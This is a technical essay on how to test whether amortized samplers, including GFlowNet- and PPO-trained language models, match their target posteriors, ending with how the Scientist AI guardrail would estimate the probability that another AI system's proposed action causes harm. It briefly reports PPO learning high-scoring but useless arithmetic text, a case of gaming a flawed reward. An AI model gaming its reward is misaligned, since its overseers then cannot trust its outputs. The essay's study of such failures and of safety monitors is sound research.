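Calibration tests have been especially important in simulation-based inference, where scientists have a simulator but often no formula for the likelihood. In *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) use the example of a ball thrown with a fixed force. If it lands 13 metres away, the angle was probably either low or high, so the posterior has two regions. They draw 1,000 angles from the prior, simulate a throw for each, and train a network to assign high probability to the true angle given the distance. Apart from a constant, the training loss is the average forward KL over data sets, which gives this network an advantage over a GFlowNet trained on its own draws.

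*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested several kinds of neural network, as well as older methods that don't use one. Every algorithm could produce overconfident posteriors, in which credible regions contain the true value less often than they should. Combining several networks into an ensemble reduced the problem. An ensemble usually has a wider posterior than its members because it includes every region that any of them covers, but it can't recover a region that they all miss.

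Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, argues that overconfidence is worse than underconfidence in science. A posterior that is too narrow may lead researchers to reject a correct theory, while one that is too wide can only prevent them from rejecting a wrong one. He describes two remedies, both of which reduced overconfidence in the experiments. Balancing adds a penalty during training that favours calibrated or underconfident results. Bayesian neural networks account for uncertainty in the network's own parameters and can help when simulations are scarce. But a wider posterior doesn't necessarily give more probability to a distant region, so neither remedy replaces a test for regions the sampler has missed.

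The 2021 results don't imply that current networks are generally overconfident. In *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries*, Hough and Bloom (2026) trained a network to infer 16 properties of pairs of stars from their brightness and other measurements. They report that it was well calibrated in SBC and coverage tests on nearly 5,000 simulated systems that weren't in its training data.

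The same study illustrates why amortization makes these tests practical. Standard sampling takes roughly 100 to 1,000 processor hours for each pair of stars, so testing it on 5,000 simulated pairs would take at least half a million hours. The network needs only a short run for each pair, and simulating its training data took about as much computation as a standard analysis of a single pair. This works only for networks that take the data as an input. Running SBC on a GFlowNet trained for a single data set requires training a new network for every simulation, and the results then apply to the training method rather than to the network already in use.

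### Recalibration

If a test shows that the samples are too narrow, a developer can use the same simulations to widen them. In one of Cai and colleagues' two methods, a program takes the true value from each simulation, subtracts the mean of the sampler's draws and divides by their standard deviation. The results are z-scores, which have a standard deviation of 1 if the sampler is exact. If their standard deviation is 3, the program moves all future samples three times as far from the mean.

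Cai and colleagues tested this on a normal model, using samples they had deliberately made three times too narrow. At that width, 90 per cent intervals contain the true value only 42 per cent of the time. The method estimated that the samples were too narrow by a factor of 3.08, and correcting for this raised coverage to 90.9 per cent.

Stretching works well when the width is the only error, but it can hide the fact that the sampler misses a region. Suppose A is a normal distribution around 0 and B is one around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the sampler draws only from A. The z-scores then have a standard deviation of 3.16. After stretching, the sampler's 90 per cent interval runs from −5.2 to 5.2, which includes practically all of A and nothing from B, so its coverage is correct. But the stretched sampler gives values above 8 a probability of 0.6 per cent instead of nearly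 10 per cent. A test of only the 90 per cent intervals would miss this error, but a test at the 95 per cent level would reveal it.

CP4SBI, the method of Cabezas and colleagues, corrects credible regions instead of samples. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from simulated examples that the network has not trained on. The simplest version computes a score, such as −q, for the true value in each example. The 95 per cent region contains every value whose score is no higher than a threshold slightly above the 95th percentile of these scores. Coverage averaged over data sets is then at least 95 per cent, however bad the sampler is, because a new true value is as likely as any of the earlier ones to have an extreme score.

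This can bring back part of a lost region. If the sampler misses B on every data set but gives objects in B more probability than objects outside A and B, the corrected 95 per cent region will contain all of A and about half of B. The draws do not change, so any probability a user computes from them is as wrong as before.

The guarantee also holds only on average across data sets. A failure on one data set in a thousand hardly moves the threshold, and the region for that data set will still leave out B. Cabezas and colleagues developed local versions to address this. One uses a regression tree to group data sets with similar scores and sets a separate threshold for each group, so the guarantee holds within each group. By the usual formula, a 95 per cent threshold requires at least 19 examples, so a group containing only the one-in-a-thousand failures would take about 19,000 simulations to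 fill, even if the tree could identify them. The other version uses the network itself to estimate how the scores should be distributed for each data set, and its local coverage becomes correct as the network approaches the true posterior. The local methods improved the credible regions on standard benchmarks. On one benchmark with two crescent-shaped regions, the tree version came closer to the exact regions than a single threshold did.

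### When the model is wrong

All these tests draw the true values from the assumed prior and the data from the assumed likelihood. Talts and colleagues stress that SBC checks only the computation. It can detect a mismatch between the simulator and the sampler. In their experiment, the simulated values came from a prior ten times wider than the one used for inference, and the histogram was ∪-shaped. But if the simulator and the sampler use the same mistaken prior, the histogram will be flat.

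This problem, called model misspecification, can make coverage badly wrong on real data. Suppose the noise in the normal example really has variance 4, but both the simulator and the sampler assume 1. An exact sampler for the assumed model passes every test in this section, yet its 90 per cent intervals contain the true value only 70 per cent of the time on real data. Recalibrating on data from the same simulator would not fix this.

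Real data may also look unlike anything in an amortized network's training set. Deistler and colleagues warn that the results can suffer severely when no parameter setting makes the simulations resemble the observations. Hough and Bloom's simulator takes each star's properties from models of single stars, which may be inaccurate if the two stars have exchanged matter. They acknowledge that some of their results may depend on these models. Good calibration on 5,000 simulated pairs is no evidence that the models are accurate, because the simulator used them to generate the pairs.

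Talts and colleagues recommend looking for misspecification with posterior predictive checks, which simulate new data from the posterior draws and compare it with the real data. In the example with the wrong noise level, an analyst with repeated measurements of the same θ would see that the real measurements vary about twice as much as the simulated ones.

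## Evidence from samplers built on language models

In most of the examples so far, a researcher wrote down the prior and the likelihood. A language model can supply both, because it assigns a probability to any text. The unknown x is then a text, such as a missing sentence or the reasoning that leads from a question to its answer.

### A posterior over missing text

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, trained language models to sample such texts. (This is a different Hu from the one behind the loss theorems.) One of their examples is a story that begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". The task is to sample the sentence in between, and the reward is

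R(x) = P(x | beginning) · P(ending | beginning, x),

where P is the probability under an existing language model, the base model. The first factor is the prior and the second is the likelihood.

Suppose the base model gives "She ate a mouse" a prior probability of 0.001 and gives the ending a probability of 0.01 after that sentence. For "She sat by the door", these probabilities are 0.004 and 0.0005. The base model writes from left to right, so it would produce the second sentence four times as often as the first. The posterior takes the ending into account, so it makes the first sentence five times as likely as the second. Z is the total probability of the ending, summed over every possible middle.

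For reasoning, the question replaces the beginning and the answer replaces the ending. If users won't know the answer, the network receives only the question and must be trained to write reasoning that fits the right answer.

The sampler starts as a copy of the base model. Hu and colleagues train it with a loss related to trajectory balance that compares flows over every segment of a text and needs no separate estimate of Z. The training texts are the sampler's own samples, samples drawn from it with more or less randomness, and texts stored earlier. Since q(x) is easy to compute for any text, a checker can compute exact importance weights.

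### Fidelity and accuracy in the first experiments

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues compared a sampler directly with its target. They asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model's answers had a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution, roughly the same as choosing evenly among only three or four numbers. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to 0.0000975.

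This result is as good as the test could show. If the figure comes from the 512,000 plotted draws, counting noise alone would give an exact sampler a divergence of about 0.000098. The true total variation distance is then probably below 0.5%. The experiment shows that the loss works on a large network, but it has only 101 possible outputs and a target known in advance, so it provides little evidence about posteriors over long texts.

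Their other experiments used real hidden texts and measured something else:

| Task | Base model | Measure | GFlowNet | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing sentence in a story | GPT-2 Large | Similarity to the human sentence (BERTScore) | 0.184 | 0.094 |
| Subjective or objective review, 20 labelled examples | GPT-J, 6 billion | Accuracy | 81.1% | 69.1% |
| Arithmetic with four numbers | GPT-J, 6 billion | Accuracy | 75.4% | 19.6% |
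| Arithmetic with five numbers, more than in training | GPT-J, 6 billion | Accuracy | 40.7% | 12.8% |

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced more diverse sentences after being trained to continue a prompt with likely sentences than diverse beam search, a standard search method, and its sentences were at least as likely. These gains are useful, but none of them measures how far the sampler's distribution is from the posterior.

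The arithmetic results even suggest that the network did not match its target. It was supposed to write steps such as "8 + 7 = 15, 15 + 2 = 17", with a calculator filling in the results. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the correct steps had a log reward of −11.72, while a text that only repeated the sum had −2.39. An exact sampler would write the repetition about 11,000 times as often as those steps. For 1 − 9 + 8, a useless text had about two million times the reward of the correct steps.

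The network seems to have been accurate because it missed a region that held most of the target's probability. If it was trained on these rewards, matching the target exactly would have made it write useless texts almost all the time. The 50 worked solutions that Hu and colleagues put into the store at the start may have kept training close to correct steps. Without them, accuracy on four numbers fell from 75.4 to 5.8 per cent. This explanation is more likely than the one Hu and colleagues give, which is that the network succeeded by matching the entire distribution and that this makes it robust to a flawed reward.

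### Exact draws from a language-model posterior

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the distance itself. Their target is P(x) · φ(x), where φ scores a complete text, for instance with a classifier's probability that the text is toxic. The sampler generates K texts in parallel. For each unfinished text, a learned "twist" estimates the average φ over the base model's possible completions. The sampler uses these estimates to copy promising texts and drop the others, much like the sequential Monte Carlo described earlier.

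The average log of the resulting estimate of Z is a lower bound on log Z. For the upper bound, one of the K texts is an exact draw from the target. The program keeps at least one copy of it through every resampling step and generates the other K − 1 texts as usual. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows. With log Z and some exact draws, a checker can estimate the KL divergence in both directions for any sampler whose q(x) can be computed.

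Zhao and colleagues get exact posterior draws in two ways. The first is the simulation trick from bidirectional Monte Carlo, in which the base model writes 25 tokens and the first 15 are an exact posterior draw given the last 10. This works only for endings the model wrote itself, not for endings a user has chosen.

The second way is rejection sampling, which works for a prompt the user chooses if φ never exceeds 1. The base model generates a text x, and the program accepts it with probability φ(x). The accepted texts are exact draws from the target, and each takes 1/Z attempts on average. If the target is stories to which a classifier gives a more than 99 per cent probability of being toxic, each accepted story can take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

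Rejection sampling partly solves the problem that Grosse and colleagues had with real data. The likelihood of a written answer is a probability and so never exceeds 1, which means rejection sampling can produce exact draws of the reasoning behind a real answer if the base model gives that answer often enough. Each draw takes about 100 attempts for an answer with a total probability of 1 per cent, but an impractical 10¹² attempts for one with a probability of 10⁻¹². The posterior differs most from the prior for such improbable answers.

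The table lists reverse KL (before the slash) and forward KL (after it), in nats, for three of the training methods compared. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method, minimizes reverse KL in this setting. DPG (distributional policy gradient) minimizes forward KL. The contrastive method trains the twists, which also define a sampler.

| Training | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Missing text |
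|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

The reviews came from GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters, and the other texts came from a story model with 33 million. The best forward KL in the table, 0.47 nats, guarantees only that TV is at most 0.49. In the missing-text task, the network took the ending as an input, and the figures are averages over 2,000 endings. The divergences there are too large to give a useful bound on TV. Reverse KL is larger than forward KL on this task, so the samplers' main fault was writing texts that are very improbable under the posterior. DPG did best on this task, probably because it trained on exact draws.

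Running many texts in parallel can correct much of the error. On the rare toxic stories, plain importance sampling from the base model generally found no suitable text. Resampling with learned twists eventually brought the two bounds close together, and the sampler defined by the twists needed far fewer parallel texts to do the same.

### Collapse under reward-maximizing training

Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning to earn a high score r(x), not to match a distribution. If the average score is all that counts, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring texts, so collapse is a correct solution. Many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. The best policy is then

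p(x) ∝ P(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. As Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, explain, this is a posterior with the original model as its prior, and training on the network's own draws minimizes reverse KL to it. Collapse is an error in this case, and one that reverse KL penalizes only lightly.

For the random-integer task, Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-J with PPO, rewarding every valid integer equally. The model learned to give mostly valid numbers, but their distribution, already skewed before PPO, stayed highly skewed. Once all answers are valid, the average reward is the same however the probability is divided among them, so the reward does not push the distribution towards uniformity.

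In the arithmetic task, PPO learned to produce the useless repetitions and reached only 13.7 per cent accuracy on problems with four numbers. The reward was as much at fault as the training, because the repetitions did score higher.

Zhao and colleagues' figures are better evidence of collapse because they compare PPO with a known target. On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest reverse KL in the table and the highest forward KL. On missing text, its forward KL was almost three times DPG's, while its reverse KL was only about one and a half times as high. PPO would produce this pattern if it neglected parts of the target, but the effect on toxic stories is mild compared with the two-region example, where forward KL is ten times reverse KL.

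### Larger models trained to match a distribution

Bartoldson and colleagues use trajectory balance to make training faster. Many processors generate responses and add them to a shared store, while another trains the network on that store. They estimate log Z for each prompt as the average log weight of a group of responses, about 20 in some experiments, instead of learning it. This gives the log-variance loss mentioned earlier, which can also be zero on a group of responses while the network misses a region of the target.

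The networks had up to 1 billion parameters. The main results cover accuracy on school mathematics, how often a second model preferred the network's summaries, and the success and diversity of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The paper also reports an approximate KL divergence from the original model, but not from the target.

Some of these results still put a lower limit on the error. In one test, Bartoldson and colleagues varied only how often training used recent responses, which does not change the target. The share of preferred summaries was 0.67 at one setting and 0.82 at another. If both figures come from ordinary draws, then, ignoring sampling noise, the two networks differ by a TV of at least 0.15, averaged over prompts, so at least one of them must be 0.075 or more from the target.

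In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Their stated target is the original model's distribution times exp(15 · r̂), where r̂ is a normalized score for the answer. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 per cent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same question. FlowRL's solutions scored nearly twice as high as PPO's for diversity, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

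The opening figure of *FlowRL* illustrates the method as having a low KL divergence, but the main results include no measured distance from the target. Higher diversity doesn't show that a sampler matches its target, because a sampler can be more diverse than its target.

The loss itself doesn't quite aim at the stated target. Responses can run to 8,000 tokens, and their log probabilities are so large that training becomes unstable. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the log probabilities by the response length L, but leave the score and log Z_θ as they are. Setting the loss to zero and solving for q gives

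q(x) = P(x) · exp( L · (15 · r̂(x) − log Z_θ) ),

so the length now affects the probability. Suppose the original model is right half the time, and its correct answers are equally often 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long. With r̂ fixed at 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, the stated target gives each length half the probability. At zero loss, the longer answers get 61 per cent.

In practice r̂ isn't fixed either. The program computes it by subtracting the average score of a group of eight responses from each response's score and dividing by the standard deviation. For a correct answer, r̂ is about 2.5 if the other seven are wrong, but about 0.4 if six of them are also correct. The same text can therefore have different rewards in different groups, and no single distribution can bring the loss to zero on all of them. FlowRL may still be a good way to train reasoning, but even perfect training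 would not show that the model matches the stated distribution.

Sequential Monte Carlo offers some evidence that samplers perform better when they match the posterior more closely. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* applies it to Python code, database queries and molecules, and attributes the better results to a closer approximation of the posterior. The method corrects texts as the model writes them, so these results don't show that a trained network would match the posterior by itself.

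### The largest models checked

| Study | Largest model | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, random integers | 6 billion parameters | KL of about 0.0001, against a known uniform target |
| Hu and colleagues, hidden texts | 6 billion | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 350 million | KL in both directions, from exact draws and bounds on log Z |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 1 billion | Not in the main results |
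| Zhu and colleagues | 32 billion | Not in the main results |

The largest of these checks used a model with 6 billion parameters, but it covered only 101 possible outputs. The largest model checked on a posterior over whole texts was GPT-2 Medium.

A check on the 32-billion-parameter model looks feasible. If r̂ is fixed at 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, FlowRL's stated target gives a wrong answer e³⁰ times less weight than a correct one, so correct answers from the original model are practically exact draws from the target. The original model solved 52 per cent of attempts on MATH-500, one of the benchmarks, so many problems in that benchmark would need only a few attempts per draw. About thirty draws would probably include a solution method that holds a tenth of the target's probability, as in the two-region example.

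Recognizing a lost method from the importance weights would be harder. If the log ratio varies independently by 0.3 nats per token, it varies by about 9.5 nats over 1,000 tokens, nearly as much as the 11.6-nat gap in the two-region example. Sorting the solutions by method and comparing the shares, as He and colleagues did with the modes of spin models, would probably work better.

The checker would also need to use the same settings as the eventual users. Zhu and colleagues evaluated their models with reduced randomness and sampled at each step only from the most probable tokens that together held 95 per cent of the probability. A text containing even one excluded token then cannot appear. If such a rule removed 1 per cent of the probability at each step, it would exclude all but 0.004 per cent of the 1,000-token texts that the network would draw without restriction. Even a network that otherwise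 matched its target exactly would not match it under these settings.

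## How much any test can establish

The sampler's own draws are a poor way to find a region it has missed, but they contain nearly everything needed to measure the total variation distance (TV). If the sampler gives one region too little probability, it must give others too much. A checker who knows the normalizing constant Z can measure that excess without sampling the missed region. How much a test can establish therefore depends largely on whether anyone can find Z.

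### Measuring TV without finding the lost region

Since p and q both add up to 1, the total amount by which q exceeds p equals the total amount by which it falls short. Each total is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)|, which is TV. Adding up only the excesses gives

TV = Σ max(0, q(x) − p(x)) = Σ q(x) · max(0, 1 − p(x)/q(x)).

The last sum is an average over the sampler's draws. Because p(x)/q(x) equals w(x)/Z, a program only has to draw objects from the sampler, compute their importance weights and average

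max(0, 1 − w(x)/Z).

Every term lies between 0 and 1, so a few very large weights can't dominate this average. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 draws are enough to estimate the total variation distance to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, and about 18,400 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. These counts don't depend on the number of objects in the space.

Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, proved this for a uniform target and extended it to any known target. They also showed that any test that can draw from the sampler and look up its probabilities needs at least on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate TV to within ε.

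In the two-region example, every draw from A has a weight of 0.9 Z and contributes 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so a thousand draws, all from A, give the correct TV of 0.1. But if the checker estimates Z from those same draws, the estimate is 0.9 Z, every draw contributes 1 − 1 = 0, and the measured TV is zero.

If the checker uses a value Z′ instead of the true Z, the computed TV changes by at most |1 − Z/Z′|, because max(0, 1 − a) never changes by more than a does and the weights average to Z. Knowing Z to within 5 per cent therefore gives TV to within about 0.05, plus sampling error. Overestimating Z can only raise the computed TV, so an upper bound on Z gives a valid upper limit on TV. In the two-region example, a bound 10 per cent above the true Z would guarantee a TV of at most 0.18, and a bound one nat above log Z would guarantee at most 0.67. The sampler's draws provide only a lower bound on Z,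 which gives no such guarantee.

If a GFlowNet's q(x) is too hard to compute, the checker can use trajectory weights instead, but the result may be too high, as with the bounds on log Z. A perfect sampler would score 0.25 if every graph had the mismatched backward policy from the earlier two-arrow example.

Comparing two trained samplers doesn't require Z, because both sets of probabilities already add up to 1. The checker draws x from the first sampler and averages max(0, 1 − q₂(x)/q₁(x)). If the samplers disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is only weak evidence that both are right.

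### Why Z is hard to find in the worst case

Suppose each assignment of a logical formula's n yes-or-no variables has a reward of 1 if it makes the formula true and 0 otherwise. Checking one assignment is quick, but computing Z means counting the solutions. This is also a Bayesian problem, with a uniform prior over assignments and the observation that the formula is true.

Valiant showed that counting the solutions is #P-complete, as Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) explain in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*. This means it is as hard as any counting problem whose individual solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists widely believe that such problems are much harder than finding one solution.

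Even a very crude check, which doesn't need an exact count, can be hard. Suppose the objects are strings of n + 1 bits. The string of all zeros has a reward of 1, and all other strings that start with 0 have a reward of 0. A string that starts with 1 has a reward of 1 if its remaining bits satisfy a given formula, and 0 otherwise. The sampler always returns the string of all zeros. If the formula has s solutions, the total reward Z is 1 + s, and the total variation distance (TV) between the sampler and the target is s/(1 + s). TV is zero if the formula has no solution and at least one half otherwise. A fast test that could tell these two cases apart for every formula would also quickly decide whether a given formula has a solution. That problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast method that always works.

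Checking is harder if the checker can evaluate R but can't inspect its formula. Suppose B is a single string, hidden at random among 2¹⁰⁰ strings that otherwise have no reward. Every evaluation returns zero until one hits B, so each failure rules out only the string tried. After 10¹⁵ evaluations, the chance of having found B is below one in 10¹⁵, whatever the search method. To do better, a checker must know something about the reward's structure.

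A similar difficulty arises in Bayesian networks, which describe many variables by giving each one's probabilities conditional on a few others. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, state that approximating a conditional probability in such a network is NP-hard "in any sense", even with a single observed variable. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, spells out their earlier theorem, which covers both absolute and relative error. Allowing a small chance of failure doesn't help unless randomized algorithms are far more powerful than complexity theorists believe.

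Some hardness results about computing TV exactly matter less here, because a checker hardly ever needs the exact value. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) shows that computing it is #P-complete even when both distributions consist of independent variables, although their KL divergence is easy to compute. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) proves the same hardness for a Bayesian network and the uniform distribution. In these cases it is easy to draw samples and compute normalized probabilities, so a few hundred draws still give TV to within 0.1.

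### When structure makes Z easier

All these theorems concern the worst case in a large family of problems, and a particular posterior may be much easier. The hardness result for Bayesian networks relies on conditional probabilities that can be arbitrarily close to zero, because such near-certain rules make it possible to write a logical formula as a network. Huggins explains that Dagum and Luby also found a randomized algorithm that gives a good relative approximation in polynomial time if no variable's probability changes by too large a factor when the variables it depends on change.

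A posterior based on many observations can be hard even if every observation is moderately noisy. Suppose the probability of each observation differs by at most a factor of two between one explanation and another. With ten observations, the likelihoods of the two explanations can differ by a factor of about 1,000. With a hundred, they can differ by a factor of about 10³⁰, and the data can rule out an explanation almost as firmly as a logical rule would.

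Logical structure can also help. SAT solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to a formula, are often fast in practice but can be slow in the worst case. Chakraborty and colleagues show that even with such a solver, most of the usual ways to relax the counting problem don't make it easier in theory. The exception is estimating the count to within a chosen relative error with high probability. The formula for TV requires this kind of error bound. A solver can also sometimes prove that part of the space contains no solutions, which no number of samples can do.

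Z is also easy to estimate when the data aren't too improbable under the prior. Suppose a language model supplies the prior over lines of reasoning and reaches a given answer in 1 per cent of its attempts. Averaging the probability of the answer over 160,000 lines of reasoning drawn from the prior gives Z to within about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Rare, enormous values can't distort this estimate, because a probability never exceeds 1. With 738 draws from the trained sampler, the checker then knows TV to within about 0.1. This check might have been feasible for some of the language-model samplers in the previous section, but like rejection sampling, it becomes impractical when the answer is very improbable.

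### What samples alone can show

Some samplers produce draws without giving their probabilities. Huggins notes that, under reasonable assumptions about complexity, a program can sample some distributions quickly even though no program can compute their probabilities quickly. Even if such a sampler were exact, a checker would have only its draws as evidence.

The simplest version of the problem is to tell whether a sampler is uniform over m objects. Paninski's *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* solves it by counting how often the same object comes up twice. Repeats are least common when all objects are equally likely, just as shared birthdays are least common when births are spread evenly over the year.

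With a million objects and 40,000 draws, a uniform sampler produces about 800 pairs of matching draws. A sampler that misses a tenth of the objects and is uniform over the rest produces about 890. The count typically varies by about 30, so the difference would usually be noticeable. The earlier method of comparing each object's count with its expected value would take millions of draws.

Paninski's distance, ε, is the sum of |q(x) − 1/m|, which is twice TV. He proves that the test becomes reliable once the number of draws is large compared with √m/ε², and that no test is reliable with fewer than about 1.3 · √m/ε² draws. For 2¹⁰⁰ objects, √m is about 10¹⁵, so detecting a TV of 0.1 takes at least 4 × 10¹⁶ draws.

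Even this figure is too optimistic for a trained network, because the theorem is about distinguishing an exactly uniform sampler from one that is far from uniform. A network always has some small error, so a useful test has to measure the distance from uniform, not just reject any imperfect sampler. *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (2025) cites a lower bound on the order of m/log m draws for estimating this distance over m objects, which is about 10²⁸ draws for 2¹⁰⁰ objects.

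### Restricting what the sampler can return

A checker can learn more from a sampler that allows conditional sampling, in which the checker names a set of objects and gets a draw from the sampler's distribution within that set. If the set contains only x and y, the fraction of draws equal to x estimates q(x)/(q(x) + q(y)). The checker can compare this with R(x)/(R(x) + R(y)), which doesn't involve Z. *Optimal mass estimation* reports that about 1/ε⁴ conditional draws, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the distance to a known target, whatever the size of the space.

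Few samplers can restrict their draws to an arbitrary set, but many can fix some of the bits in a string and sample the rest. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) gives an algorithm that uses such draws to estimate the total variation (TV) distance between a sampler and a known target to within ζ. For strings of n bits, it needs on the order of n²/ζ⁴ draws.

A rough argument gives the same number. The probability of a string is the product of n conditional probabilities, one for each bit given the bits before it. To estimate the product with a relative error of about ζ, each factor needs a relative error of about ζ/√n, which takes on the order of n/ζ² draws. All n factors then take n²/ζ² draws. The formula for TV requires this estimate for about 1/ζ² strings, which brings the total to n²/ζ⁴.

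The table compares these kinds of access for 2¹⁰⁰ objects and a TV distance of 0.1, when the checker knows the target completely, including Z. The plain powers of ten leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Available to the checker | Task | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Draws only | Tell a uniform sampler from one with a TV of 0.1 | at least 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Draws only | Estimate the distance from uniform | 10²⁸ |
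| Draws with some bits fixed | Estimate TV | 10⁸ |
| Draws from any chosen set | Estimate TV | 10⁴ |
| Draws and their probabilities q(x) | Estimate TV | 185 |

### Testers for constrained samplers

Conditional sampling has led to working software for testing constrained samplers, which take a logical formula and a weight function and should return each solution with probability proportional to its weight. Sourav Chakraborty (not the Chakraborty behind the counting results) and Kuldeep Meel introduced the first such tester, Barbarik, in 2019. It could check only uniform sampling. *On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, 2020) extended the approach to other weights with a program called Barbarik2.

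In each round, Barbarik2 draws one solution from the sampler under test and one from an exact but slow ideal sampler. It then builds a new formula that has only these two solutions, ignoring some extra variables, and runs the tested sampler on it many times. If the tested sampler returns the solution it originally supplied much more often than it should given the weights, Barbarik2 rejects it.

Barbarik2 accepts with probability at least 1 − δ if every probability is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct value. It rejects with probability at least 1 − δ if the sum of the absolute errors is at least η. The rejection guarantee holds only if the sampler chooses between the two solutions in the new formula as it would have in the original. Meel and colleagues call this condition subquery consistency and say that nobody knows how to test for it.

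They tried three samplers on 72 benchmark formulas:

| Sampler | Accepted | Rejected | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| wUniGen, which has a proven guarantee | 35 | 0 | 37, too hard for the sampler |
| wSTS | 7 | 62 | 3, ran out of time |
| wQuicksampler | 4 | 68 | 0 |

The rejections show that the test can find real faults, and the results for wUniGen agree with its proof. An acceptance proves much less, because the test used η = 1.6, equivalent to a total variation distance of 0.8, and δ = 0.2. A sampler at a distance of 0.7 from its target could have passed without contradicting the theorem.

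Barbarik2 would probably catch the two-region sampler anyway. At these settings it runs 14 rounds, and in each the ideal sampler has a one-in-ten chance of returning an object from B. If all rewards are equal and the two-region sampler is subquery consistent, Barbarik2 would reject it about 77 per cent of the time. The ideal sampler makes this possible, and a checker with exact draws could find the fault just as well from their importance weights. Meel and colleagues assume an ideal sampler because one may be too slow for regular use but fast enough to test a quicker replacement.

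The number of draws Barbarik2 might need grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, which can be enormous. Pote and Meel (2023), in *On Scalable Testing of Samplers*, removed this dependence in Barbarik3. It sorts the solutions into groups whose target probabilities differ by at most a factor of two, checks whether the sampler gives each group the right share, and then compares pairs of solutions within the same group. The number of draws it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. But Barbarik3 needs the exact probability of each solution under the target as well as exact draws from the target. Pote and Meel got both from WAPS, a program that compiles a formula into a form that allows exact sampling.

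In tests of the sampler wSTS, Barbarik3 finished on all 39 artificial problems, which had up to 118 variables, and used at most a million samples on each. It also finished on all 87 formulas from practical applications, while Barbarik2 finished on 16. On a problem with 55 variables, Barbarik3 rejected wSTS after 125,000 samples.

Barbarik3's thresholds were looser still. It had to accept if every probability was within 5 per cent of the target and reject if TV was above 0.9, in both cases with 80 per cent confidence. Between these limits, either verdict is allowed. On one formula with seven variables, Barbarik2 accepted wSTS and Barbarik3 rejected it, but this does not necessarily mean that either program made a mistake.

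Lowering the limit on TV from 0.9 to 0.1 would require far more samples. For a formula with 55 variables, comparing groups alone would take about ten million samples, and comparing pairs could take tens of billions. Most of these samples are needed because the test is designed to work with samplers that don't output their probabilities. If wSTS could compute q(x), about 185 of its samples would be enough to estimate TV to within 0.1, because WAPS already provides the target's normalized probabilities.

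## From sampling error to a claim about the probability of harm

At their published settings, the testers for constrained samplers could accept a sampler whose total variation distance (TV) from its target is 0.7. A safety claim may need an error about a million times smaller. Suppose a developer wants to show that an AI system's next action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. If the estimate comes from an amortized sampler, as it would in Scientist AI, the sampler's error has to fit within that one in a million.

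### Harm estimates in Scientist AI

In the design that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes, Scientist AI has two parts. The world model is a network that generates theories, which are causal explanations written as logical statements, with probabilities close to the Bayesian posterior. The inference machine is a second network that takes a question and a possible answer and returns the answer's probability. For a question about harm, the correct value is an average over theories:

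P(harm | action) = Σ p(x) · h(x),

where p(x) is the posterior probability of theory x, and h(x) is the probability that the action causes harm if x is right. The sum is far too long to compute, so the inference machine learns to approximate it, and it can learn from synthetic examples that the world model generates.

When Scientist AI is used as a guardrail, it estimates the probability that each action proposed by another AI system violates at least one plausible interpretation of the safety rules. The guardrail rejects the action if this probability is above a threshold. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model for this job. The full version would be trained from scratch.

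Averaging over theories should produce a warning even when only one of several equally good theories predicts harm, but only if the sampler includes that theory.

The argument that the estimates can be trusted has three premises. The first is that the prior and the data determine one correct probability for every question, except questions that assume something with zero probability. The answer to those is 0/0, and the guardrail should reject them. The second premise is that the training objective reaches its optimum only at the correct probabilities. The trajectory balance loss, for example, is zero on every building sequence only when the probabilities are correct. The third is that more computation brings the network closer to this optimum. On this argument, computation should be the only limit on accuracy, because the program can generate unlimited training examples.

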